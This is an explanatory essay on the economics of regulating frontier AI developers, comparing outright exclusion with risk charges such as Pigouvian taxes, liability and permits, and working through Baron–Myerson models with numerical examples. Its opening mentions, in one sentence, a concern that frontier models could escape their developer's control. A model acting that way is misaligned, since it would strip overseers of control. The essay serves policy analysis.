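# Excluding high-risk frontier AI developers or charging them for their risk

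## What it means to exclude a developer or charge it for risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and researchers worry that some of these models could help an attacker cripple critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon, or could escape their developer's control. Most of the people harmed would have no dealings with the company. A government can block the release of a model it considers too dangerous, much as nuclear regulators do with reactors. It can also allow the release and charge the developer for the risk, as a carbon tax charges a factory for its emissions. Sometimes the two approaches lead to the same releases. When they don't, it is usually because the government lacks information or the developer can't pay what it would owe.

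### Frontier models and their release

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be used for a wide range of tasks. The word "could" matters because a regulator often has to act before anyone knows what a new model can do. Anderljung and colleagues also conceded that their definition was too loose to put into law.

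Lawmakers have tended to define frontier AI by something measurable. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a foundation model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, and notes that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model has. The two definitions cover different models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), the developer Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

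SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside tester doesn't count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes standalone models, applications and services as forms of deployment. The form matters a good deal for risk, because a company can switch off a chatbot but can't recall model weights that others have already downloaded. SB 53's definition also excludes a company's internal use of a model, although the law requires large developers to report on the risks of such use.

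### Lines that trigger duties and lines that stop release

People use the word "threshold" for two different things. Under SB 53, a company that crosses the compute line must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, and must report any critical safety incident within 15 days. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. None of these requirements stops the company from releasing the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is referring to this sort of threshold, which determines which companies have to disclose, undergo assessment or report, when it calls thresholds imperfect but necessary.

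A deployment threshold is a rule that lets a developer release a model only if some measured quantity, such as estimated risk, is within a set limit. Other industries have had such limits for decades. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI companies have mostly written their own deployment thresholds, in documents that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls frontier AI safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that let the company deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the relevant threshold, or if they were above it and the required safeguards were in place. A developer that fails such a test can add safeguards and try again, so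 a deployment threshold need not exclude a developer permanently.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare training compute, model capabilities and estimated risk as quantities on which to set thresholds. Training compute is easy to calculate, even before training starts, but it tracks risk so loosely that they would use it only to select models for closer scrutiny. Capability tests track risk better. A regulator would ideally use an estimate of the risk itself, but this is the least reliable of the three measures. For now, they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

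### Three routes to exclusion

Exclusion here means an outcome: a developer does not deploy, because a regulator refuses permission or because the terms make deployment unprofitable.

The most direct way to exclude a developer is to refuse it by name. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone, as Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) recounts. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, after Anthropic had put safeguards in place. An Associated Press story, Broadband Breakfast's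 *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), described the order as the most significant step the US had yet taken to restrict access to the most advanced models.

A developer can also fail a rule that applies to everyone. Anderljung and colleagues propose a standard protocol in which the assessed risk determines the terms of release, from no restriction to no deployment. Proposals often mix a general rule with case-by-case discretion. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That standard is general, but someone still has to decide whether a particular company meets it.

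The third route is for the regulator to set terms under which some developers would lose money, so that they choose to stay out rather than being refused. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) model a provider that pays a fee to enter the market and then earns revenue under a licence whose value depends on how its system does in tests. If the terms are right, a provider that doesn't meet the requirement can't expect to earn the fee back. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, this works only on providers that calculate their expected returns and act on the result.

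### Four kinds of risk charge

A risk charge is any payment that rises with the harm a developer is expected to cause or does cause. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when people do not pay the full cost of their activities. Factory smoke was one of his examples. Economists now call the unpaid cost an externality, and a tax that corrects it a Pigouvian tax. Ideally, the tax equals the extra harm that the activity does to others, so the polluter goes ahead only if the activity is worth more than its total cost, including that harm. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that frontier AI fits this pattern because companies keep the gains from release but leave the cost of catastrophic risk out of their decision. They also warn that the probability and size of such harm are speculative, which makes the right tax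 rate hard to find.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm worth 200. Its expected harm, the chance multiplied by the size, is 2. A Pigouvian tax is an *ex ante* charge based on this forecast, so the developer would pay 2 before release whether or not anything goes wrong later. Damages are an *ex post* charge. The developer pays nothing at release, but a court makes it pay 200 if the harm happens, which also averages 2.

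An insurance premium falls between them. If the developer is liable for damages, an insurer will take on the liability for about 2 plus a margin, so the developer pays earlier. The insurer, rather than a government office, then has to work out how dangerous the model is.

With tradable permits, the regulator fixes the total amount of risk, issues permits that add up to it, and lets developers set the price by trading them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable permits for AI, but to encourage efficient use of computing power. Permits for catastrophic risk would require a unit of expected harm that everyone accepts, which is much harder to agree on than a count of computing operations.

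### What the developer knows and the regulator doesn't

Economists use "type" to mean what a developer knows about itself but the regulator does not, such as its cost of meeting a standard or its true risk. A company that has spent months testing a model will usually know more about the model's weak points than any official does. Hidden types lead to adverse selection, in which terms offered to everyone attract the wrong developers. A uniform charge is low relative to a dangerous developer's risk and high relative to a safe one's, so the safe developer has more reason to leave.

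Hidden effort, which economists call moral hazard, is a separate difficulty. A developer's type is already settled when it meets the regulator, but learning that type doesn't guarantee the developer's later effort. After release, the developer can monitor its users carefully or cut the monitoring budget, and an outsider may not notice until something goes wrong.

A developer's type can also mean more than one thing, and the meanings are easy to confuse. A costly developer has to spend a lot to meet a standard, perhaps because it is small and has no safety staff. A dangerous developer has a model that is likely to do a lot of harm to other people. A developer can be one without being the other. An audit may be ruinously expensive for a small laboratory with a harmless model, while a rich laboratory may pass the same audit easily and release a far riskier model. Much of the economic theory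 of who should be left out of a contract concerns costly participants, and it can't be applied directly to dangerous ones.

### Three developers and a regulator who knows everything

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each have one model ready to deploy. The numbers can be read in units of $100 million. The gain is the total value of deploying the model, and for simplicity the developer receives all of it.

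| Developer | Gain from deploying | Expected harm to others | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 20 | −8 |

If all three deploy, total welfare (the gains minus the expected harm) is 28 − 25 = 3. If the regulator charges each developer its own expected harm, A pays 2 and keeps 8, B pays 3 and keeps 3, and C stays out because it would have to pay 20 for a gain of 12. Total welfare rises to 11, the most that any combination of the three can produce. The charges don't affect this total because the government receives what the developers pay.

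A ban on any developer whose expected harm exceeds 5 gives the same result: A and B deploy, C does not, and welfare is 11. Permits also give this result. If the regulator issues five, each covering one unit of expected harm, A can pay up to 5 per permit, B up to 2 and C up to 0.6, so A and B buy them all.

The charge and the ban differ in who ends up with the money. Under the charge, the government collects 5, which it could set aside for victims. Under the ban, A and B keep their full gains of 10 and 6, while the public bears an expected harm of 5 and gets nothing in return.

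The ban also does well here partly because its line happens to fall in the gap between 3 and 20. If a fourth developer had a gain of 30 and an expected harm of 6, the ban would lose a net benefit of 24 that the charge would keep. But a regulator who knows every gain and every expected harm doesn't need a single line. It can refuse exactly those developers whose expected harm exceeds their gain, and then the ban and the charge agree in every case. Similarly, if B could spend 1 to cut its expected harm from 3 to 1, the charge would give it a reason to do so and the ban at 5 would not, but a regulator who knew about the precaution could order it.

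The example also shows why cost and danger need separate treatment. Suppose every developer must spend 7 on paperwork that makes no model any safer. This rule excludes B, the least profitable developer, because its gain is only 6. C, the most dangerous developer, pays and deploys, and total welfare falls to −14.

### Where the two approaches come apart

The choice between excluding and charging therefore matters only when something fails, and the following sections take these failures in turn.

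The regulator may not be able to observe the developers' types. Suppose it knows only the average expected harm of the three developers, about 8.3, and charges each of them that amount. B leaves. The average for A and C is 11, and when the regulator raises the charge to match, A leaves as well. That leaves only C, the one developer that should have stayed out. C leaves too once the charge rises above 12, its gain from deploying, so nobody deploys and welfare is zero. A ban is no easier to run without this information, since the regulator can't tell which developers' harm exceeds 5.

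The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If C sincerely estimates its expected harm at 4, a tax of 20 still keeps it out, but the prospect of damages does not, because C expects to pay only 4 and so deploys. Which outcome is better depends on whose estimate is right.

The developer may also be unable to pay. Suppose C's expected harm of 20 is a 1 in 100 chance of harm worth 2,000, and everything C owns is worth 500. A court can't collect more than that, so C's expected payment is only 5, less than its gain of 12.

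Finally, a limit or charge may be based on a poor measure of risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed a shared speed limit based on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training (lower is better). Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied with figures that IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capability. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149, because later training can add a great deal of skill without changing the loss. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and a charge based on loss would have been higher for GPT-4.5.

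## When the best contract shuts out the least efficient developers

When a regulator can't see developers' costs, the best terms it can offer may be ones that the developers with the highest costs refuse, even if their AI models would be worth releasing. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) worked this out for monopolies, such as electricity and water companies, whose costs the government doesn't know. The firms in their analysis differ only in cost, and none of them is dangerous.

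### The Baron–Myerson model

The regulator first announces a price and a subsidy or tax for each cost the firm might report. The firm, which knows its true cost, then reports a cost and gets the corresponding price and subsidy or tax. The regulator never learns the true cost, but it knows how likely each possible cost is.

Participation is voluntary, so the terms must let any firm that operates at least break even. They must also ensure that no firm can gain by misreporting its cost. Requiring truthful reports doesn't reduce what the regulator can achieve. If a firm with a cost of 4 would predictably report 8 under some scheme, the regulator can offer it the same terms for reporting 4, so it has no reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle.

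Subject to those conditions, the regulator tries to maximize the public's gain plus α times the firm's profit, where the weight α ranges from 0, at which profit counts for nothing, to 1, at which a dollar of profit counts as much as a dollar of public gain. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give two reasons why a regulator might choose a weight below 1: shareholders may be richer than consumers, or they may live in another jurisdiction. The second reason could apply to many governments that regulate frontier AI, since most of them host none of the leading developers.

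The public's gain and the firm's profit add up to the total value created, so the objective equals total value minus (1 − α) times profit. A regulator with α below 1 will therefore give up some total value if doing so reduces the firm's profit enough.

### Two developers and one payment

Suppose releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision and a release is worth S = 10 to the model's users. An efficient developer can deploy to the required standard at a cost of θL = 4, and an inefficient one at a cost of θH = 8. A share ν of developers are efficient. The regulator knows ν but can't tell which kind of developer it is dealing with. A release by either kind is worth more than it costs, with a net value of 6 for an efficient developer and 2 for an inefficient one.

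A regulator who knew each developer's cost would pay the efficient one 4 and the inefficient one 8. Both would deploy, and the public would keep all the net value. This plan fails when costs are hidden, because the efficient developer would report a cost of 8 and keep the extra 4. Any two developers that deploy must receive the same payment, since otherwise both would report whichever cost brought the higher payment.

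That leaves two sensible payments. A payment of 8 attracts both kinds of developer and gives the efficient one a profit of 4, called its information rent, which it earns only because it could pretend to be inefficient. A payment of 4 attracts only the efficient developer and leaves it no rent. Any payment between 4 and 8 gives the efficient developer more without attracting the inefficient one.

The regulator can also express this choice as a licence fee, where the developer collects the full 10 from users and pays the regulator for permission to deploy. A fee of 2 is equivalent to a payment of 8, and a fee of 6 to a payment of 4. If half of developers are efficient, the expected results per developer are as follows.

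| Licence fee | Who deploys | Public's gain | Developer's profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both kinds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | Efficient only | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The higher fee reduces total value by 1 and moves 2 from developers to the public. The regulator's payoff is 2 + 2α with the low fee and 3 with the high one, so it prefers to exclude the inefficient developer if α is below 1/2.

In the three-developer example with full information, the charge and the ban divided the money differently but led to the same releases. When the regulator doesn't know the developers' costs, it can't change who gets the money without also changing who deploys.

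### The shutdown condition

The general case takes only a few more steps. If the regulator pays θH, the public keeps S − θH whichever kind of developer turns up, and the developer's expected profit is ν(θH − θL). The regulator's payoff is

S − θH + αν(θH − θL).

If the regulator pays θL, only the efficient developer deploys and it makes no profit, so the payoff is ν(S − θL). Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives the shutdown condition. Excluding the inefficient developer is better when

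(1 − ν)(S − θH) < ν(1 − α)(θH − θL).

The left side is the value the regulator expects to lose by turning away inefficient developers. The right side is the rent it expects to save on efficient ones, multiplied by how much it dislikes paying rent.

With the numbers above, the condition becomes 2(1 − ν) < 4ν(1 − α). A regulator that puts no weight on profit (α = 0) should exclude inefficient developers once more than a third of developers are efficient. As the share of efficient developers rises, a generous payment wastes more rent and a low one excludes fewer developers. At α = 1 the right side is zero, so exclusion is never worthwhile. A regulator with α = 1 could set the fee at zero, let each developer keep the whole value of its release, and rely on it to deploy exactly when that value exceeds its cost.

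It can help to rewrite the condition as a comparison between S and an inflated cost. The regulator excludes the inefficient developer if

S < θH + [ν/(1 − ν)](1 − α)(θH − θL).

The right side is the developer's real cost plus a surcharge for the rent that the regulator must pay other developers if it includes this one. With half of developers efficient and α = 0, an inefficient developer's real cost is 8, but its inflated cost is 12, which is more than the release is worth. At α = 1/2, the inflated cost is exactly 10 and the regulator is indifferent. In Armstrong and Sappington's chapter, the same expression is the price that a regulator should set for a high-cost firm that can sell any quantity.

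The regulator gains nothing by compromising and letting inefficient developers deploy with some probability x between 0 and 1. An efficient developer that posed as inefficient would then gain only 4x, so the rent falls, but the value from inefficient developers falls in the same proportion. Raising x therefore changes the regulator's payoff at a constant rate, so the best x is either 0 or 1. Mishra and Patil (2024), in *Undominated monopoly regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a monopolist that can vary its output. They find that, for any given belief about costs, a regulator does not need lotteries over who may operate.

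### Where the weight on profit comes from

A government that cares equally about developers and the public may still have a reason to exclude the least efficient developers. Taxes discourage useful work, so a dollar of tax revenue costs the economy more than a dollar. Armstrong and Sappington call the extra cost per dollar Λ, and cite the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's estimate that it is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones. Licence revenue lets a government tax less, so each dollar of it is worth 1 + Λ dollars.

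With this change, the example's shutdown condition is the same except that Λ/(1 + Λ) replaces 1 − α. At Λ = 0.3 that fraction is about 0.23, and the regulator should exclude inefficient developers only if more than about 68% of developers are efficient. At Λ = 1 the cutoff falls to 50%. So if a developed country's government doesn't object to profits, exclusion is worthwhile only when a fairly large majority of developers are efficient, at least with these costs.

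The regulator's estimate of ν matters just as much, and for frontier AI it would be little better than a guess, because only a few companies build such models and their costs of meeting a new standard depend on technology that changes every few months. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study monopoly regulation without assuming a known distribution of costs, and look for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm's situation.

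Mishra and Patil also consider a regulator that is unsure of the distribution of costs and judges each policy by its worst expected result. If one possible distribution puts the most weight on high costs, the regulator should act as if that distribution were true. In the licence example with α = 0, suppose the regulator thinks the efficient share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A fee of 2 earns 2 whatever the share is. A fee of 6 earns 3.6 if the share is 60% but only 1.2 if it is 20%. A cautious regulator therefore charges 2 and keeps everyone in. This caution about costs favours admitting more developers, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by caution about AI.

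### Many possible costs

Developers' costs will vary more smoothly than a two-type model allows. Let F(θ) be the share of developers whose cost is at most θ, and f(θ) the density, which measures how many developers have costs close to θ. If the regulator offers a payment k, every developer with a cost below k deploys.

Raising k by a small amount brings in developers in proportion to f(k), and each adds S − k in value. It also raises the profit of all the developers already in, whose share is F(k), and each extra dollar of profit costs the regulator 1 − α. The regulator should stop raising k when the two effects balance. A developer with cost θ should therefore deploy if

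S ≥ θ + (1 − α)F(θ)/f(θ).

The right side is again a real cost plus a surcharge for rent. For most standard distributions, this sum rises steadily with θ, so the rule gives a single cutoff.

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(θ)/f(θ) equals θ, and the cutoff is S/(2 − α), or 1 if that is smaller. If S = 0.8, a regulator who knew each developer's cost would want every developer with a cost below 0.8 to deploy. When costs are hidden, the cutoff is still 0.8 at α = 1, but it drops to 0.53 at α = 1/2. At α = 0, where the regulator puts no weight on profit, the cutoff is 0.4, which excludes half of the developers an informed regulator would want to deploy.

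In Baron and Myerson's model a firm can also sell more or less of its product, so the regulator has a milder option than exclusion. The regulator can make an inefficient firm charge a higher price and therefore sell less. An efficient firm then gains less by posing as inefficient, because it would earn its cost advantage on fewer units.

Suppose users buy 10 − p units at a price of p, costs per unit are spread evenly between 4 and 8, and α = 0. A firm with unit cost c then charges 2c − 4. A firm with a cost of 5 charges 6 and sells four units, instead of the five it would sell if its price equaled its cost. At a cost of 7, the price is 10 and sales are zero, so the regulator excludes firms with higher costs.

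Fixed costs lead the regulator to exclude more developers. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) summarizes the standard version of the model, in which a firm may operate only if consumer surplus at the regulated price is at least as large as the fixed cost. (Consumer surplus is the amount by which the product's value to its buyers exceeds what they pay.) If the fixed cost is 2, the highest acceptable price in the example is 8, and the cutoff drops from 7 to 6. A safety evaluation that costs the same for a small release as for a large one is a fixed cost, so requiring one makes it harder for the regulator to keep an inefficient developer in the market on a reduced scale.

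### Exclusion without danger

In all these examples, the excluded developer would have created value. The developer with a cost of 8 would have produced something worth 10 and harmed nobody. The regulator excludes it to leave less rent to other developers or to raise more revenue. If the regulator could learn everyone's costs, it would admit the developer.

Developer C in the earlier example was different, because its release would have done more harm than good. A fully informed regulator would keep it out, whatever weight it put on profit. The shutdown condition by itself doesn't justify refusing developers like C, because it contains no term for harm. It also doesn't support the claim that a safety standard does no damage when it drives out small or inexperienced companies, because in the model their departure is a loss that the regulator accepts in return for money.

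### If harm rises or falls with cost

Adding harm to the model is easy. Suppose an efficient developer's release causes expected harm hL to outsiders, an inefficient developer's release causes hH, and neither developer pays for it. The regulator now prefers a fee that excludes the inefficient developer to one that admits both when

(1 − ν)(S − θH − hH) < ν(1 − α)(θH − θL).

Only the inefficient developer's harm appears, because the efficient one deploys under either fee.

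If harm rises with cost, perhaps because a disorganized company is bad at both compliance and security, exclusion becomes more attractive. With S = 10, costs of 4 and 8, and α = 0, an hH of 1 lowers the share of efficient developers needed for exclusion to be the better choice from 1/3 to 1/5. Once hH exceeds 2, the inefficient developer destroys value, and the regulator should exclude it at every α and ν. A high fee then keeps out the right developer, but only because the more dangerous developer also has higher costs.

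The opposite pattern is at least as plausible. A developer may have low costs because it does little safety work beyond the minimum that the standard requires. Suppose the efficient developer does harm of 3 and the inefficient one does none, with equal numbers of each. The efficient developer is still worth having, since it creates value of 6 and does harm of only 3. At α = 0 the regulator's payoff is 0.5 with the low fee and 1.5 with the high one, so it still charges 6 and excludes the harmless developer. Exclusion halves the number of releases but removes none of the expected harm, so the average harm per release doubles.

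If the efficient developer's harm rises to 7, its release destroys 1 of value. The regulator would then like to admit only the inefficient developer, but no fee does this, because a developer with a cost of 4 will accept any terms that a developer with a cost of 8 accepts. A fee of 6 admits only the efficient developer and gives a payoff of −0.5, so the regulator would do better to set a fee that nobody will pay. Charging 2 and admitting everyone is better than admitting nobody only if α is above 3/4.

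This problem goes beyond the two-type example. For developers to report their costs truthfully, a lower-cost developer must be at least as likely to deploy as a higher-cost one, even if the regulator would prefer the reverse. A licence fee can therefore remove only the highest-cost developers. If the low-cost developers are the most dangerous, raising the fee makes the remaining group more dangerous on average. If the harm a developer causes doesn't affect its own payoff and is unrelated to its cost, a fee can't sort developers by danger.

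A developer's costs can have several parts that vary in opposite directions. *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, by Armstrong and Sappington, shows that a seemingly small change to what the firm knows can remove the rent entirely. Suppose one developer has low running costs and high set-up costs, and another has the reverse. A developer that exaggerates its running costs then has to understate its set-up costs, and the second lie reduces what it gains from the first.

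With the earlier demand curve and running costs of 4 and 8 per unit, users buy six units at a price of 4 and two at a price of 8. If set-up costs differ by 8 to 24, neither developer gains by posing as the other. The regulator can price at running cost, reimburse the set-up cost and pay no rent, so it has no reason to exclude either developer. A regulator would therefore need to know which costs developers are hiding, how those costs are related and how large they are before using the shutdown condition.

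### Regulation without payments

Baron and Myerson's regulator can tax or subsidize the firm by any amount, but many real regulators can do neither. Amador and Bagwell study a regulator that can only limit which quantities, and therefore which prices, the firm may choose. An AI regulator is in a broadly similar position if it can attach conditions to a release but can't charge fees or pay for safety work.

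Amador and Bagwell find conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. The regulator sets the cap so that a threshold firm just breaks even. Firms with higher costs don't operate, and firms with lower costs charge the cap or their own monopoly price, whichever is lower. The regulator therefore chooses how many firms to exclude when it chooses the cap.

The earlier demand curve shows the trade-off. Half of firms have a unit cost of 4, half have a unit cost of 8, there are no fixed costs and α = 1, so the regulator cares only about total value. A price cap of 8 allows both kinds to operate, but the low-cost firm charges its monopoly price of 7, and average total value is 7.75. A cap of 4 shuts out the high-cost firm but makes the low-cost firm sell six units instead of three, which raises average total value to 9. If the regulator could make payments, it would have the low-cost firm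 charge 4 and the high-cost firm charge 8, and would pay the low-cost firm enough to report its cost truthfully. Both kinds would then operate, and average total value would be 10.

A regulator with α = 1 would never exclude a firm in the Baron–Myerson model, but it may do so if a cap is its only tool, in order to get lower prices and higher output from the firms that remain. Amador and Bagwell assume that even an unregulated monopolist of any type is better than no production, so a regulator can gain from excluding one type only through the effect on other types.

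Whether the best cap excludes anyone depends on costs and demand. If a cap is the right policy, it excludes nobody when high costs are at least as common as low ones and consumer surplus grows at a steady or slowing rate as output rises. The regulator then sets the cap just high enough for the firm with the highest costs to break even. Other firms may still have to charge less than they would like.

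With linear demand, the result can reverse. Suppose costs are evenly spread, there is a fixed cost, and α = 1. The best cap is then below even the lowest-cost firm's monopoly price, so every firm that operates charges the cap. Amador and Bagwell show that the regulator must then exclude some high-cost firms, unless a cap high enough to keep every firm operating would already bind on all of them.

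### Taxes without subsidies

In *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, Wei and Zou (2026) study the case in between, where the regulator can tax the firm but can't subsidize it. They give the example of the European Union's limits on state aid, under which a French ferry company that served Corsica had to repay €220 million in illegal aid. A government that can tax AI developers but has no budget to pay for their safety work faces the same restriction.

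In Wei and Zou's model, the firm chooses a price and the regulator adds a tax per unit that depends on that price. A tax that rises with the price discourages high prices, but any firm that charges a high price anyway passes the tax on to its customers, who buy even less. Wei and Zou ask when discouraging high prices is worth this further drop in purchases.

They find that no intervention is best exactly when the following quantity never falls as cost c rises:

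(unregulated price − c) × f(c) − (1 − α)F(c).

The first part is the firm's markup multiplied by the density of firms with that cost. The second part represents the regulator's dislike of profit. The condition is easier to meet if demand responds little to price, if high costs are common, or if α is close to 1. A tax then greatly reduces high-cost firms' sales and has little effect on anyone's price.

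Two of their examples show how much the answer depends on demand. In the first, a 1% price rise always reduces sales by η%, with η above 1, and costs are evenly spread. The condition becomes 1/(η − 1) ≥ 1 − α. If η is 2, the regulator should leave the firm alone however little it values profits. If η is 5, it should do so only if α is at least 3/4. In the second, demand is a straight line and costs are again evenly spread. The markup then shrinks as cost rises and the condition fails at every α, so some tax is always better than none.

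Wei and Zou show that when a tax is worthwhile, its best form is what they call a progressive price cap, provided that higher costs are no more common than lower ones, the cost distribution and the demand curve are suitably smooth, and the fixed cost is small. The tax is zero up to a benchmark price. Above that price it is positive and rises with the price, and it can become too high for any firm to pay. The lowest-cost firms charge what they like, firms in the middle may charge the benchmark price, and high-cost firms pay some tax. Those with the highest costs may have to leave the market.

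One illustration compares this schedule with a hard cap. The most that any user would pay is 1, and the benchmark is 0.5. Under the hard cap, the tax on prices above 0.5 is so large that nobody buys, which excludes every firm with a unit cost above 0.5. Under the gentler schedule, the tax is half the amount by which the price exceeds 0.5. Sales then reach zero only at a price of 5/6, so a firm with a unit cost of 0.7 can still operate on a small scale.

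Wei and Zou's result is not evidence for charging AI developers on a similar schedule. Such a charge would be zero below a safe level of risk and eventually too high for anyone to pay, so it would combine a risk charge with a deployment threshold. But Wei and Zou's tax depends on price, and it works because firms with higher costs choose higher prices and so sort themselves along the schedule. A developer with a riskier model has no similar reason to put itself in a higher bracket. Wei and Zou's regulator is also trying to lower prices, while a safety regulator is trying to prevent harm to people who may never use the product.

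### Several hidden characteristics

So far we have mostly assumed that the developer has one hidden characteristic, or two that move together. In a 1996 paper on pricing by a firm with several products, Mark Armstrong showed that when buyers differ in several hidden ways, the seller typically does best by excluding some of them. Amador and Bagwell cite his paper as an analysis of exclusion in a different context, but its central argument transfers easily to licence fees.

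Suppose a release is worth 10, α = 0, and a developer's total cost lies between 0 and 2. A fee of 8 keeps every developer in and raises 8 from each. If the total cost is a single hidden number spread evenly over that range, raising the fee to 8.1 drives out the 5% of developers with costs above 1.9. Average revenue across all developers, including those driven out, falls to about 7.7, so the regulator should exclude nobody.

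Now suppose the total is the sum of two independent hidden costs, such as the cost of testing and the cost of security, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer's total is close to 2 only if both costs are close to 1, which is rare. Raising the fee to 8.1 drives out 0.5% of developers, and revenue rises to about 8.06. A small fee increase of ε collects about ε more from each developer who stays and drives out a share ε²/2 of developers. If the increase is small enough, the extra revenue always exceeds the lost revenue, however valuable the releases are.

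The best contract typically excludes some developers, but the share can be small. The best fee in this example is about 8.12, which excludes fewer than 1% of developers and raises revenue by less than 1%. If a release is worth only 3, the best fee excludes about 15%. At α = 1, this argument for exclusion no longer applies, because the regulator values the extra revenue only as much as what developers lose.

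The argument also depends on there being very few developers at the costly extreme. Suppose 5% of developers have the highest possible cost on both counts, and the rest are spread out as before. Any fee above 8 now excludes all of that 5% and raises at most about 7.66, so the regulator should go back to charging 8 and keeping everyone. Similarly, in models with only two types, Armstrong and Sappington note that the regulator should keep both whenever the value of output is far enough above its cost. In the first example, with half of developers efficient and α = 0, that happens once a release is worth more than 12. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so their costs are more likely to fall into a few separate clusters than to have the smooth spread that makes exclusion typical.

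## How a charge on risk changes which developers deploy

A licence fee drives out the developers with the highest costs. A flat risk charge, where every developer pays the same amount to deploy, drives out the ones with the least to gain from deploying. Whether this makes the public safer depends on whether those developers are the more dangerous ones. The shutdown condition doesn't settle this, because it assumes that firms differ only in cost.

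### One charge for three developers

In the earlier example, developers A, B and C gain 10, 6 and 12 from deploying and cause expected harm of 2, 3 and 20. Welfare is highest, at 11, when only A and B deploy. A uniform charge equal to the average harm, about 8.3, drives out B, and raising it to the average harm of A and C drives out A too.

The table covers every possible uniform charge. In the last column, B and C have swapped harms, so B's is 20 and C's is 3, but the average harm is unchanged.

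| Uniform charge | Who deploys | Welfare | Welfare if B and C swap harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | A, B and C | 3 | 3 |
| Between 6 and 10 | A and C | 0 | 17 |
| Between 10 and 12 | C | −8 | 9 |
| Above 12 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

In the original example, no uniform charge does better than charging nothing. After the swap, a charge of 8.3 gives the best possible result, because the developer with the least to gain is now the dangerous one. A regulator who knows only the average harm and each developer's gain can't tell which situation it is in, because these are the same in both.

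Whether to raise the charge depends on the harm done by the developers who are close to leaving, which may be very different from the overall average. Suppose the charge is t, and let h(t) be the average harm done by developers whose gain from deploying is also t. Raising the charge slightly drives them out, which loses t of gain and avoids h(t) of harm for each one. The increase is worthwhile only if h(t) is greater than t.

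Setting the charge t so that h(t) equals t can go badly wrong if harm rises faster than gain. Suppose gains range from 0 to 10 and each developer's harm is its gain squared, divided by 5. Gain and harm are then equal at 5. Developers with smaller gains do less harm than good (a gain of 4 comes with a harm of 3.2), while developers with larger gains do more harm than good (a gain of 8 comes with a harm of 12.8). Only developers with gains above 5 would pay a charge of 5, so it would exclude every developer that does more good than harm and admit all the others.

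Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, studied the same problem for people who can vary how much they do. If demand depends only on price, the best uniform charge is the average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each person's demand responds to the price. Suppose one developer does harm of 1 per unit of deployment and another does harm of 9, and raising the charge by 1 makes the first cut back by three units and the second by one. The best charge is then (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3, which is below the simple average of 5 because a higher charge would mostly discourage the safer developer.

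Even the best uniform charge may achieve little. Cars differ in how much pollution they emit per gallon of fuel, but a gasoline tax is the same for all cars. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best such tax removes less than a third of the economic loss from the pollution. A charge per unit of computing power would have a similar weakness if models trained with the same amount of computing power differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

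### Why a menu can't reveal harm

Instead of setting a single charge, the regulator could offer a screening menu, a set of options designed so that each type of developer picks the one meant for it. For example, it might sell a cheap licence for a small release and an expensive one for a large release, in the hope that dangerous and safe developers would choose different licences.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) shows that this can't work if the harm a developer does to others doesn't affect its own payoff. The paper models consumers whose use of a good affects other people, as vaccination does. We can apply the model to AI by treating developers as the consumers and the scale of each deployment as the quantity.

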